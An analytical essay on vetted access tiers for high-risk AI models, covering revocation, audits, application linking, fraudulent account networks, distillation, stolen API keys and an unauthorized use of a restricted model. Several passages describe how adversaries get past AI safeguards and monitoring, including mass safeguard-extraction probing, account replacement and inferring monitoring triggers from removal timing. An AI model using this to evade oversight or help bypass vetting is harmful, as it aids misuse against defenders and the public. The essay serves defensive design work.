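Grading works best when the higher level includes a step that the adversary cannot do alone. Cyber work has many possible dividing lines, such as those between finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and attacking a live system. In its May demonstration, OpenAI drew the line at the live system, so a verified user could get a working exploit but not help with running it against a real target. That would hold back a beginner, but a skilled attacker can do the rest without help and would find the lower level nearly as useful as the full one.

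Cyber attacks also often take many attempts, which gives caps and monitoring time to work. If a company sets a limit in the wrong place, defenders can sometimes repair the damage by fixing the flaw or restoring their systems from a backup.

Biology is harder to divide because helpful and harmful work can involve the same steps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A company could not approve the drug research while withholding knowledge of the toxin.

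Anthropic initially transferred almost all biology questions on Fable 5 to a less capable model because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. In August it cut these transfers by about 85%, mainly by allowing everyday health questions, teaching and more clinical work, but it still transferred questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Safer biology questions can therefore be graded by subject, but Anthropic did not try to make finer distinctions within the dangerous subjects for ordinary users. It now relaxes the safeguards for professionals through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

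The filter also blocks some questions that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Someone who probes for the exact point where blocking starts therefore finds the edge of the margin, which is some distance from anything dangerous. A vetted tier could likewise set its standard higher than its operators think necessary. Either margin means refusing some honest users, which is why Anthropic narrowed the filter's margin.

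How much one answer matters depends on who receives it. A beginner would need help with many stages of a biological project, as well as materials and laboratory skill, so a cap or a trial period might still stop them. A state weapons programme may already have everything except the solution to one problem. If the lower level might supply that solution, access to it could be worth 60 units to the programme in the earlier example, instead of 10. The programme's expected gain would then be 17 units under the two-level design, compared with 10 under a single tier, and neither a cap nor a later downgrade could take the answer back.

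## How much does revocation recover?

Revocation stops an adversary from getting more help but cannot take back the help already given. How much it recovers depends on how soon the company notices the misuse and how long the adversary needs to get another account. Closing an account within a month achieves much less if the same group can get another in five weeks than if it needs a year.

### What a company can take back

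If a criminal group misuses an approved account for ten weeks before the company closes it, the group loses the account and any unfinished work. It keeps the exploits it has written, whatever its members learned from the model, and the method that got the account approved. It also has some idea of how long such an account lasts.

The group may keep its old conversations after revocation. OpenAI tells individuals that losing Daybreak access does not delete their ChatGPT account or existing chats. This seems reasonable, because people can lose access for innocent reasons, such as a change of plan, and an adversary could have copied the chats anyway.

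A company can sometimes reduce the value of what the adversary keeps after revocation. If it finds in its records that the model helped exploit a previously unknown software flaw, it can report the flaw to the software's maker, and the exploit should stop working on systems that install the fix. Biology has no such remedy, so revocation tends to recover less there.

### Records and monitoring

To find misuse after the event, a company needs a record of what the customer did. Anthropic retains most cyber customers' data and by default requires human review of conversations that its software flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support such reviews, so for now Anthropic limits the programme there to organisations that it has exempted from data retention. Anthropic presumably trusts these customers, but if one turned hostile, Anthropic might have few records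 of what it had done.

OpenAI handles data retention separately, so approval for Daybreak neither grants nor removes zero data retention. Customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must first set up an additional system called Private Safety Processing.

The company also has to recognise misuse among much legitimate work that looks similar. If monitoring flags 60% of adversaries and 1% of honest customers each month, then in the earlier tier, with 900 honest customers and two adversaries, it will flag seven or eight honest customers for every adversary. A company that closed every flagged account would remove about 102 honest customers in a year. Somebody therefore has to investigate the flags, and the adversary may keep their access in the meantime.

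The investigation can be difficult because the evidence may be outside the conversation. OpenAI's rules forbid dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission or beyond the permission given, but an exploit looks the same whether or not it breaks these rules. A reviewer could ask the customer to prove that the target's owner agreed to the test, but an adversary would then know that the company was suspicious.

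Departures from the approved purpose are easier to spot, as when the crop laboratory starts asking about human diseases. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that an applicant published, likewise limited approval to the uses described in the application. Anthropic added that it would still block ransomware development, so repeated attempts at that would be fairly clear evidence of misuse.

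### The powers companies reserve

Anthropic's published powers are broader than those OpenAI describes in its help pages for Daybreak, although OpenAI's contracts may give it others:

| | Anthropic's cyber programme | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds for removal | Breaking its policies, working outside the approved uses, or serving customers without approval | An individual's plan or account security no longer qualifies, or another "eligibility or policy decision" |
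| Lesser measures | Can narrow access | Can block, slow or reroute individual requests |
| Explanation to the user | Not stated | Notice identifies a plan or security requirement that the user no longer meets |
| Way back | Not stated for removed customers | After a plan or security fault, correct it and reapply, with no guarantee |

Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether a violation justifies narrowing or withdrawing access. This lets it act on strong suspicion without first proving a crime. It also makes honest customers depend on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as a violation.

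Some of Anthropic's rules need no judgement. For example, if an organisation using the API exceeds the user limit for Red Team Access or Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. This discourages customers from quietly sharing access, but one careless administrator could interrupt a whole team's work.

A government can force a much less selective removal. In June 2026, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after releasing them. According to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), it did so to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. Fable had been unavailable for two weeks when the article appeared. The shutdown also cut off Americans who were using the models for defence, though the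 directive did not cover them. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis.

### How long a misused account lasts

The earlier example of random audits assumed that each audit of a misused account has a 50% chance of detecting the misuse. Suppose the company improves this to 60% and still audits 10% of accounts each month. It then has a 6% chance of catching a given misused account each month (0.1 × 0.6), so the account has a 94% chance of surviving. Its chance of surviving a whole year is:

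0.94¹² = 48%

More generally, if the company audits a share *q* of accounts each month and an audit detects misuse with probability *s*, a misused account survives *n* months with probability (1 − *qs*)ⁿ and lasts 1 ÷ (*qs*) months on average.

| Accounts audited each month | Chance that an audit detects misuse | Chance of surviving a year | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 48% | 17 months |
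| 10% | 90% | 32% | 11 months |
| 30% | 60% | 9% | 6 months |
| 30% | 20% | 48% | 17 months |

In the last row, the company triples its audits but makes each one so superficial that it detects only a third as much, so the account lasts exactly as long as before.

Random audits also rarely stop short jobs. If the company spreads the audits in the first row evenly over the month, an adversary who needs a week has a 1.4% chance of losing the account before finishing, compared with 31% for one who needs six months. A later audit may still uncover the short job, but the adversary will already have what they wanted.

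These figures assume that every audit has the same chance of success against every adversary. Suppose instead that audits always expose 60% of adversaries and never the other 40%, who keep to requests that fit their cover story. The chance of surviving a year rises only from 48% to 57%, but the chance of surviving five years rises from 2% to 40%. More audits of the same kind would not find the other 40%, so the company would need different evidence, such as a complaint from a victim.

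### How quickly the adversary returns

A group that loses an account can try to get another. If it always does, it alternates between periods with and without access. Let *D* be the average number of days until the company revokes an account, and *W* the average number of days the group then needs to regain access. The share of time it has access is:

*D* ÷ (*D* + *W*)

Suppose a programme revokes misused accounts after 30 days on average, and the group makes one new attempt a week, each with a 20% chance of approval. The group needs five attempts on average, so *W* is 35 days and it has access 46% of the time (30 ÷ 65). If the company cuts the chance of approval to 2% by linking new applications to the old account, *W* rises to 350 days and the group has access only 8% of the time.

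Faster revocation helps too, but it has an awkward side effect:

| Average days to revocation | Pass rate per weekly attempt | Share of time with access | Days of access a year | New accounts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 46% | 168 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 20% | 22% | 81 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 2% | 8% | 29 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2% | 3% | 10 | 1.0 |

When the company revokes accounts after ten days instead of 30, the group has access for less than half as many days but gets more accounts, because it starts looking for the next one sooner. This helps the company if the group needs weeks of continuous work, but it gives the group more opportunities if it can get what it wants on the first day of each account. Linking reduces both the days of access and the number of accounts, which makes it especially valuable in biology.

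Linking also makes each replacement more expensive. At $1,000 per application, an account costs the group $5,000 on average when 20% of attempts pass and $50,000 when 2% do. Many groups would give up at the higher price and would then have even less access than the table shows.

In the model, the group seeks a new account only after losing the one it has. A better-organised group would keep applying and hold spare accounts. In the first row of the table, that would raise the share of time with access from 46% to nearly 60%. Using five applicants at once after each removal would raise it to 74%, if the company decided on each independently.

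The 30-day average is also optimistic for a company that relies on random audits alone. In the earlier audit example, accounts last about 17 months. The group would then have access 93% of the time at a 20% pass rate and 59% of the time at a 2% pass rate. To bring the average down to 30 days with audits that detect 60% of misuse, the company would have to audit each account about every 18 days. In practice, it would need automatic monitoring to find most misuse and could use random audits to look for what the monitoring missed.

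### Removal as feedback

An adversary whose account is revoked learns that something went wrong, and may be able to guess what from the timing. If an account closes minutes after a request to attack a hospital's network, the adversary will avoid such requests on its next account. Closing accounts in monthly batches instead would help hide the trigger, much as weekly changes to safeguards do.

Suppose the company in the first row of the table closes misused accounts monthly. Accounts then last 15 days longer on average, which raises the group's share of time with access from 46% to 56%. But if the group learns from immediate removals to avoid whatever triggers them, its later accounts may last 60 days, giving it access 63% of the time. In this example, monthly removal is better if the group would learn enough from an immediate removal to make later accounts last more than 15 days longer. Weekly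 removal is often a better compromise, because it would add only three or four days and still make it harder to tell when misuse was detected.

Delaying revocation hides less from a group with several accounts. The group can use one account for finding flaws, another for writing exploits and a third for attacking live systems, then see which ones the company closes in the next round. The company can prevent this comparison by simultaneously closing all the accounts it has linked to the group. The group would learn that the company had connected the accounts, but not which activity had exposed them. Investigators may need some delay anyway to find the other accounts.

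Delay is hardest to justify when one more answer could cause great harm. A company that suspects a customer of planning a biological attack should cut off access at once, whatever the customer learns from it. In less urgent cases, the company could block the dangerous requests immediately and close the account later. Approved customers sometimes have legitimate requests blocked by mistake, so a customer learns less from a block than from a closure.

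The reason a company gives for removing access also matters. A user in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* described a July 7, 2026 email in which OpenAI said it had removed their access only because they no longer had an eligible paid plan. An honest customer can fix that, and an adversary learns almost nothing about the monitoring from it. A notice that identified the suspicious requests would help an honest customer explain them but would also show an adversary what to avoid. The company could instead ask the customer to account for all their recent work.

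### People who turn hostile after approval

Initial vetting cannot stop someone who becomes hostile later. In their study of trusted travellers, Jackson and colleagues call this the "good gone bad" problem and recommend repeating the background check. If the check is yearly, an attacker can plan on a full year of trusted status. The researchers judged that six months or more of that status would probably worry security planners, partly because about half of attacks by international terrorist groups had taken more than a month to prepare. They suggested adding one or two checks a year at partly random times, which could double or triple the cost per member.

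An invented calculation shows why one check a year may not be enough. Suppose people turn hostile at random times, each check has a 70% chance of noticing, and a check costs $100:

| Checks a year | Average time from turning hostile to removal | Yearly cost per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 months | $100 |
| 2 | 5.6 months | $200 |
| 3 | 3.7 months | $300 |

With one check a year, removal takes 11 months on average rather than six, because a check that misses the change leaves the person approved for another year. Each extra check saves less time than the one before.

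Fully random timing also has a drawback. If checks came at random moments, still averaging one a year, the gaps between them would vary, and the average time to removal would rise from 11 months to 17. But a fixed date is worse against someone who can choose when to turn hostile, such as a criminal who buys an approved firm the day after its check. Choosing a random date within each half-year avoids very long gaps while keeping the exact date uncertain.

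An approved organisation can also change as people join it. Anthropic lets approved customers add people without a new application, and Defense Access has no default limit on how many. A hospital could therefore give access to a new employee whom Anthropic has never checked. Jackson and colleagues' background check would miss this, because it concerns the original applicant. An AI company could ask for an updated list of users and owners at each review and, between reviews, look for sudden changes in how the customer uses the model.

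Some companies already make approved users requalify, though mainly by meeting security requirements. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals who did not adopt a hardware key by OpenAI's deadline would return to the standard level of access. This requirement does not prevent misuse by an account owner who has turned hostile.

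Automatic expiry limits the damage even when nobody notices a problem. Until December 15, Anthropic's Defense Access accepts only API keys (the codes that let software use the model) that expire within seven days, so a thief who copies one can use it for a week at most. Approval could also expire automatically. If it lasted three months in the audit example, a misused account would last about 86 days on average instead of 17 months, and a group with a 20% pass rate would have access 71% of the time instead of 93%.

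Repeated reviews would also remove some honest customers. If each review wrongly refused 10% of them, and errors were independent from one review to the next, only 66% would still have access after four reviews. A company could reduce these losses by asking only what had changed since the last review and by letting customers keep their access while they corrected a mistake.

### The August 2026 removals

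In August 2026, OpenAI had to repeat the vetting of approved users because of its own error. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) had reported the programme's new two-tier structure on August 11. Eight days later, people on OpenAI's forum began reporting that their Blue access had disappeared. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one said they had passed verification on August 11, and another said they lost access a day after getting it. Several had received no warning.

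OpenAI's staff replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. By August 20, OpenAI had said on its help page that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It told people to reapply by following emailed instructions, and said it would judge them under its current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

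Some of those who reapplied said they could not get back in. One said they followed OpenAI's instructions, failed three times and then could no longer start the process. Another got an error as soon as they clicked the link in the email. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, the user whom OpenAI found ineligible after more than a month of access said Support could not restore the earlier approval. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people lost access or regained it.

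The forum thread also shows how much people can learn from removals by comparing notes. Before OpenAI's staff replied, one user had reasoned that so many people losing access at once pointed to a system fault rather than a problem with any individual. Another posted status messages showing that OpenAI's system still listed their account and plan as eligible, which ruled out two possible explanations. A group of adversaries with several accounts could reason the same way. Anyone whom OpenAI had removed for misuse that day might at first have blamed the fault, but would have had reason to doubt that explanation if they never received the email.

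OpenAI has not said whether the fault let in people who should have failed. If it did, restoring everyone's access would have repeated the mistake, and some of the later refusals may have been correct. If the fault only affected the records of people who had properly passed, honest users lost access because of OpenAI's error. Either way, OpenAI could have let accounts with no sign of misuse keep Blue access for a few weeks while it checked them again. That would have given any adversaries among them a little more time at the lower tier, but honest users would not have lost their tools without warning.

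## Has probing been seen, and can adversaries go around the vetting?

A limited search of company threat reports and news from 2026 found no documented case of a group probing a vetted AI tier with repeated applications. But adversaries have run thousands of fraudulent accounts on ordinary AI models, and outsiders have gained access to at least one restricted model without applying. Models that anyone can use are enough for many other adversaries.

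### What is documented

The closest thing to a public report of fraudulent applications is one sentence in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company said in February that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. It did not say how many of the fraudulent accounts came through the security programmes, or whether those accounts got fewer refusals than ordinary accounts.

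Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published seven months later, warned that some groups seek restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. Its examples involve stolen credentials rather than false applications. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased version of Claude. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

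Anthropic's September report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, all the misuse in the report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, rather than Fable or the restricted Mythos. That is mildly reassuring, though Anthropic can only report the misuse it finds.

| Activity | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Repeated applications to learn how a vetted tier decides | None found |
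| Fraudulent accounts opened through security research programmes | Anthropic reports them, without numbers |
| Attempts to steal access to an unreleased model | One detailed case, which failed |
| Use of a restricted model through a contractor | One case, in April 2026 |
| Bribery of an approved user | None found |

### Why outsiders might not hear of it

A company may never notice a successful probe, because it looks like an ordinary application, and a failed one leaves no victim to complain. A company that does notice has good reason to keep quiet, because explaining how it caught one group would help the next. The Record's *North Korea IT worker scheme expands outside US tech* reports that Okta, which sells login and identity software, similarly would not explain how it had traced North Korean job applicants, for fear of tipping them off.

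If companies noticed one probing group in five and publicised a quarter of the cases they noticed, the public would hear about 5% of groups. The chance of hearing about none would be 60% if ten groups had probed these tiers, and 8% if 50 had. On these invented figures, the lack of public cases is decent evidence against widespread probing but very weak evidence against a few careful attempts.

### Job applicants with many identities

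The best-documented parallel comes from hiring. North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs under false or borrowed identities. Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* linked more than 130 identities to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies. The interviews span the four years to mid-2025, and Okta acknowledges that they are a small sample of the whole scheme, as CyberScoop reported.

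That is about 50 interviews per identity, but only 1.3 per company. The workers could learn what employers in general respond to, but had little chance to learn any one employer's rules. By contrast, only a few companies offer vetted AI tiers, so a group probing them would have to keep returning to the same screeners, who might recognise it.

The evidence that these workers learn from their results is indirect. About half of the organisations they targeted were outside the technology sector, and 27% were outside the United States. Okta's researchers thought that greater awareness of the scheme might be one reason for this spread. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI banned accounts that had used its models to prepare materials for what looked like several deceptive job-seeking campaigns. Both findings suggest that the applicants adapt, but neither shows anyone comparing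 the personas that employers hired with those they rejected.

The American side of the North Korean IT worker scheme shows how a group can get identities that pass a check. In April 2026, two Americans were sentenced to 108 and 92 months in prison, according to National Law Review's *DOJ's Big Win in North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026). They kept employers' laptops in the United States so that the workers seemed to be there. The scheme involved 80 or more stolen identities, over 100 American companies and more than $5 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

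SecurityWeek reported that three other Americans pleaded guilty after being accused of providing their own identities to the workers. In a related scheme, one helper earned more than $89,000, about a tenth of the wages the victim companies paid. A group that wanted access to an AI tier could hire people in the same way. A photo ID and a live selfie would correctly confirm the applicant's identity but wouldn't show who would use the account.

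A case in Spain looks more like repeated probing of a single check. Police accuse one man of posing as 30 people in 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates by video, using software that replaced his face. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026) reports that a lag in the video exposed his real face.

Fraud against government benefits and businesses happens on a far larger scale. An executive at Socure, which sells identity checks and so has an interest in the problem, told a congressional hearing about a ring that invented 24,148 identities and made 35,894 fraudulent applications in about 30 days. Many of the attacks came within 48 hours of the identity's creation, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud fuels debate over continuous identity verification*. Anthropic requires a small testing firm without a recognised credential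 to have been registered for at least a year, which would stop identities that new but not a group that registered its companies a year ahead.

### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Adversaries have also created accounts in bulk at AI companies, mainly for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers often legitimately distill their own models. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. None had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

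Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers with large pools of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new ones replaced those that Anthropic closed. Moonshot spread its work over several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

A campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba was much larger, with 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, it made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic closed one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another, so the group already had spare accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the allegations, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). OpenAI also told a congressional committee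 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, as Just Security reported.

These networks show that well-funded groups can replace ordinary accounts faster than a company closes them. They are much weaker evidence that such groups could do the same in vetted tiers, because opening an ordinary account usually takes little more than an email address and a means of payment. A group that can open 5,000 ordinary accounts may be unable to produce even five accredited testing firms to apply for vetted access.

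One of the AI companies ran something very close to a probe, but against Claude's safeguards rather than a vetting process. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's step-by-step reasoning, most of which Anthropic hides because it is valuable for training other models. Most of the techniques failed, and the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Experiments on that scale would be impractical if each one required an application to a vetted tier instead of a single request.

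Users banned from ordinary accounts can also regain access very quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Some of their work involved making a virus more transmissible. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform using new subscriptions under fresh identities. If each account lasts 30 days and takes three days to replace, a group has access about 91% of the time.

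### Getting in without applying

An adversary can use someone else's approval instead of seeking their own. Anthropic describes an activist who attacked European political parties and related organisations for a month using only stolen API keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The keys also hid the activity among the real owners' requests. If one of those owners had been a vetted customer, the activist might have gained that customer's wider permissions. The hardware security keys that OpenAI requires for Blue protect a person's login but not an API key left in public code.

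Criminals may also reach an account through another service connected to it. In July 2026, three security researchers broke into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some people who used OpenAI's community forum, including employees. It took them less than three days, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They were looking for flaws to report to OpenAI and hoped this would earn them access to one of its less restricted cyber models.

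Resellers let many people share one account. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* found more than half a dozen advertisements for cheap access to AI models on underground forums and messaging services. One seller, which accidentally exposed its user count, had 881 customers and charged some of them 5% to 15% of the official price. It paid for their use with the free credits that cloud companies give new customers. The public could already buy these models, so the findings do not show a market in vetted access.

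Sharing an account also defeats any check on the person who opened it. Anthropic found a reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Buyers also take risks, as another group that claimed to sell access to Claude gave its customers a different model and stole their login details.

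A group can also trick an honest person into passing the check on its behalf. The criminal who sought the unreleased Claude model had lured people into completing genuine identity checks for other services and then taken over the verified sessions. Nobody has publicly reported the same trick against a vetted AI tier.

### The Mythos Preview incident

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a small group of outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview. They belonged to a private online chat group that collects information about unreleased AI models. They got in through the systems of one of Anthropic's vendors, apparently with help from someone working for a contractor, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

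The public learned of this two weeks later because the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's systems. The group said it acted out of curiosity. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group had used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story.

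Stricter vetting of Anthropic's launch partners would not have stopped the outsiders, because they never applied for access. A criminal group with the same access could have used the model for two weeks and would have had no reason to contact a journalist.

David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, but the incident is not evidence of that.

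The point about numbers is easy to illustrate. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of selling it, sharing it or losing it to a thief, independently of everyone else:

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2% |
| 75 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

The two smallest numbers are Anthropic's limits for an organisation in its higher cyber tiers. Those limits reduce the risk from each customer, but a tier with 100 customers of 75 people each would still be almost certain to have a leak. Contractors add to the total, and a company will miss them if it counts only its customers' approved users.

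### When another model will do

Many adversaries do not need a vetted tier. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used ordinary Claude models to break into a technology provider and an airline, among others. They took more than a terabyte of data from one victim. The security company Check Point found that most malicious users would rather bypass the safeguards on mainstream models than run their own models, according to Biometric Update's *Mastercard, Identomat, TrueDoc pitch layered IDV to detect synthetic identity fraud*.

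When one model's safeguards hold, an adversary can try an older model or a competitor's. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. The banned biology platform automatically sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse.

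Switching can still leave the adversary with a weaker model. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu's adaptation to mammals could use only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic's classifiers blocked the work on stronger models. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. A stronger model would probably have contributed more.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest substitute to control. The best are some months behind the strongest public models, but nobody can revoke them, and their developers cannot see how people use them on their own computers. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may shorten the delay. Anthropic's own research found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the answers contain little about those subjects.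 The new model does not inherit the original's safeguards. People who use fraudulent accounts to distill a public model can therefore weaken a vetted tier without gaining access to it.

A tier protects only to the extent that its capability is hard to get elsewhere. Let *V* be what the capability is worth to an adversary, and *S* what the best substitute is worth. Let *a* be the chance of eventually passing the vetting, and *b* the chance of getting in some other way, such as with a stolen account. If the two chances are independent, the tier adds this much to what the adversary already has:

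[1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] × (*V* − *S*)

Suppose *V* is 100 units and the company improves its vetting so that *a* falls from 10% to 1%:

| Adversary's alternatives | Gain with the old vetting | Gain with the new vetting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| A substitute worth 70 units | 3 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| A 20% chance of getting in another way | 28 | 20.8 | 7.2 |
| Both | 8.4 | 6.2 | 2.2 |

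The same improvement in vetting achieves about a quarter as much when the adversary has both alternatives. In that case the company would do better to work on stolen accounts and contractors. If it left the vetting unchanged and halved *b* to 10%, the adversary's gain would fall from 8.4 units to 5.7.

A good substitute also makes probing less worthwhile. In the earlier example, access was worth $30,000 and each application cost $1,000, so the group's deterrence threshold was a 3.3% chance of approval. If a free model provides 70% of that value, access adds only $9,000 and the threshold rises to 11%. The group's first application had a 5% chance of approval, so the group would no longer apply. This may be one reason why no probing case has come to light. If so, probing could become more common when a vetted model is far better than any substitute.

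How good the substitutes are depends on the task. OpenAI's general model completed almost none of the advanced cyber requests in the company's August test, so it would have been a poor substitute for vetted access on that work. For help with phishing emails, it would probably be almost as good.

Substitutes also improve, so strict vetting is useful only for a limited time. If an open-weight model will match a restricted one in eight months, vetting gives defenders at most eight months to fix the flaws the model can find. After that, strict vetting for the same capability mainly burdens honest applicants. The company could then relax it and keep the strictest checks for whatever its newest model does better.

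## How can an operator notice probing and measure what gets through?

An operator can notice probing by linking applications that come from the same person or group, but only if it keeps records of the people it refused. It can measure what gets through by sending test applicants of its own. A few tests can expose weaknesses but can't show that there are none.

### Linking applications

A group can invent a new name for every application, but some things are harder to replace. The company therefore compares each new application with all the earlier ones, including refusals, and looks for features that match:

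| Feature | Why a group might reuse it | Innocent reason for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Identity or company documents | Convincing ones are expensive | A thief used an honest person's details |
| Device or network | Separate equipment takes money and care | Colleagues share an office |
| Payment card | Cards in other people's names are hard to get | An employer pays for the whole team |
| Referee | Few people will vouch for a false applicant | A senior scientist vouches for several junior ones |
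| Project description | The group copies text that passed | Members of a laboratory describe the same project |

Anthropic used similar evidence to trace the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it blamed on three Chinese AI companies. Anthropic says the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Technical details of other requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. But Anthropic could compare millions of requests from those accounts, while an applicant to a vetted tier may submit only a form and a few documents.

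One match is rarely enough to link two applicants, because there are so many pairs. The 1,010 applicants in the earlier example form 509,545 pairs. Suppose five of the ten adversaries belong to one group, which gives the company ten pairs to find, and everyone else is unrelated. Suppose also that project descriptions are nearly identical in 40% of the group's pairs and in one of every 5,000 unrelated pairs, while payment cards match in 30% of the group's pairs and in one of every 100,000 unrelated pairs.

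| What matches | Matching pairs from the group | Matching unrelated pairs | Chance that a match is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project description | 4 | 102 | 4% |
| Payment card | 3 | 5 | 37% |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The last row assumes that the two kinds of match are independent, which is wrong for colleagues. Members of a laboratory that pays with one card probably also share one project description. Eight honest members applying separately would produce 28 pairs that match on both features, far more than the adversaries would. If the company automatically refused anyone linked to a forged document, one member who forged a document could get the other seven refused.

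Blocking duplicates can also harm victims of identity theft. *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Bagdoyan, 2025) covers this problem in the US government's health insurance marketplace. Seto Bagdoyan, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, reported that more than 29,000 Social Security numbers were each used to get over a year's worth of subsidised cover in 2023. One number appeared on more than 125 policies. Officials said they do not block a second enrolment under the same number because the first may belong to a thief and the real owner still needs insurance.

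A link is therefore a better reason to ask questions than to refuse. Carter and Butchello (2026) suggest in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that, for the riskiest tools, a screener could contact someone else at the applicant's institution who knows about the project. Honest colleagues should pass that check easily. The check is more reliable if the screener finds the contact independently instead of using a phone number from the application.

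### What probing looks like in the records

Here is an invented set of applications that a company has linked because they came from the same device:

| Day | Name | Employer | Age of account | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Software company | 1 month | Refused |
| 10 | B | Security company | 1 month | Refused |
| 19 | C | Software company | 14 months | Refused |
| 28 | D | Security company | 14 months | Approved |
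| 31 | E, F and G | Security companies | 14 months | Under review |

Each application looks ordinary by itself, but together they look like an experiment in which someone tried each feature separately, then both at once, and then copied the profile that passed. The company should review D again, because it approved D without considering the three refusals.

Honest applicants also fail and try again, and Anthropic encourages them to return with stronger evidence. But their names and work histories stay the same, and they usually stop once the company approves them. A run of copies of an application after its approval is therefore a stronger warning than the refusals before it. A careful group would use different devices and wait before sending the copies, so a company that doesn't find this pattern can't conclude that nobody is probing.

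### One party, many identities

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities by one party a Sybil attack. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which is about networks in which computers store data or do work for one another. Douceur proves that, except under unrealistic conditions, such a network cannot keep out false identities without a trusted authority to certify each identity.

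As a defence, a network can make every newcomer prove that they have resources, for instance by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. But if it tests newcomers one after another, a single computer can pass any number of times, because it is free again after each test. A deposit that an AI company returned on approval would have the same flaw, since a group could reuse the money for its next application. Keeping the deposit while the account stayed open would work better, though a rich group could still afford many more accounts than a poor researcher.

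Recommendations fail for a different reason. If a network accepts anyone whom *q* existing members vouch for, a group that gets *q* identities accepted can vouch for an unlimited number of others. If an AI company admitted anyone whom two customers recommended, a group would need only two approved accounts to do this. The company could limit the damage by letting each customer recommend only one or two people.

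AI companies already rely on trusted authorities, such as the governments that issue photo IDs. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more private way to count people. An issuer, which could be a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them at most one credential. When the person joins a service, their device proves cryptographically that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. The service sees a pseudonym that is fixed for that person on that service and different on every other service.

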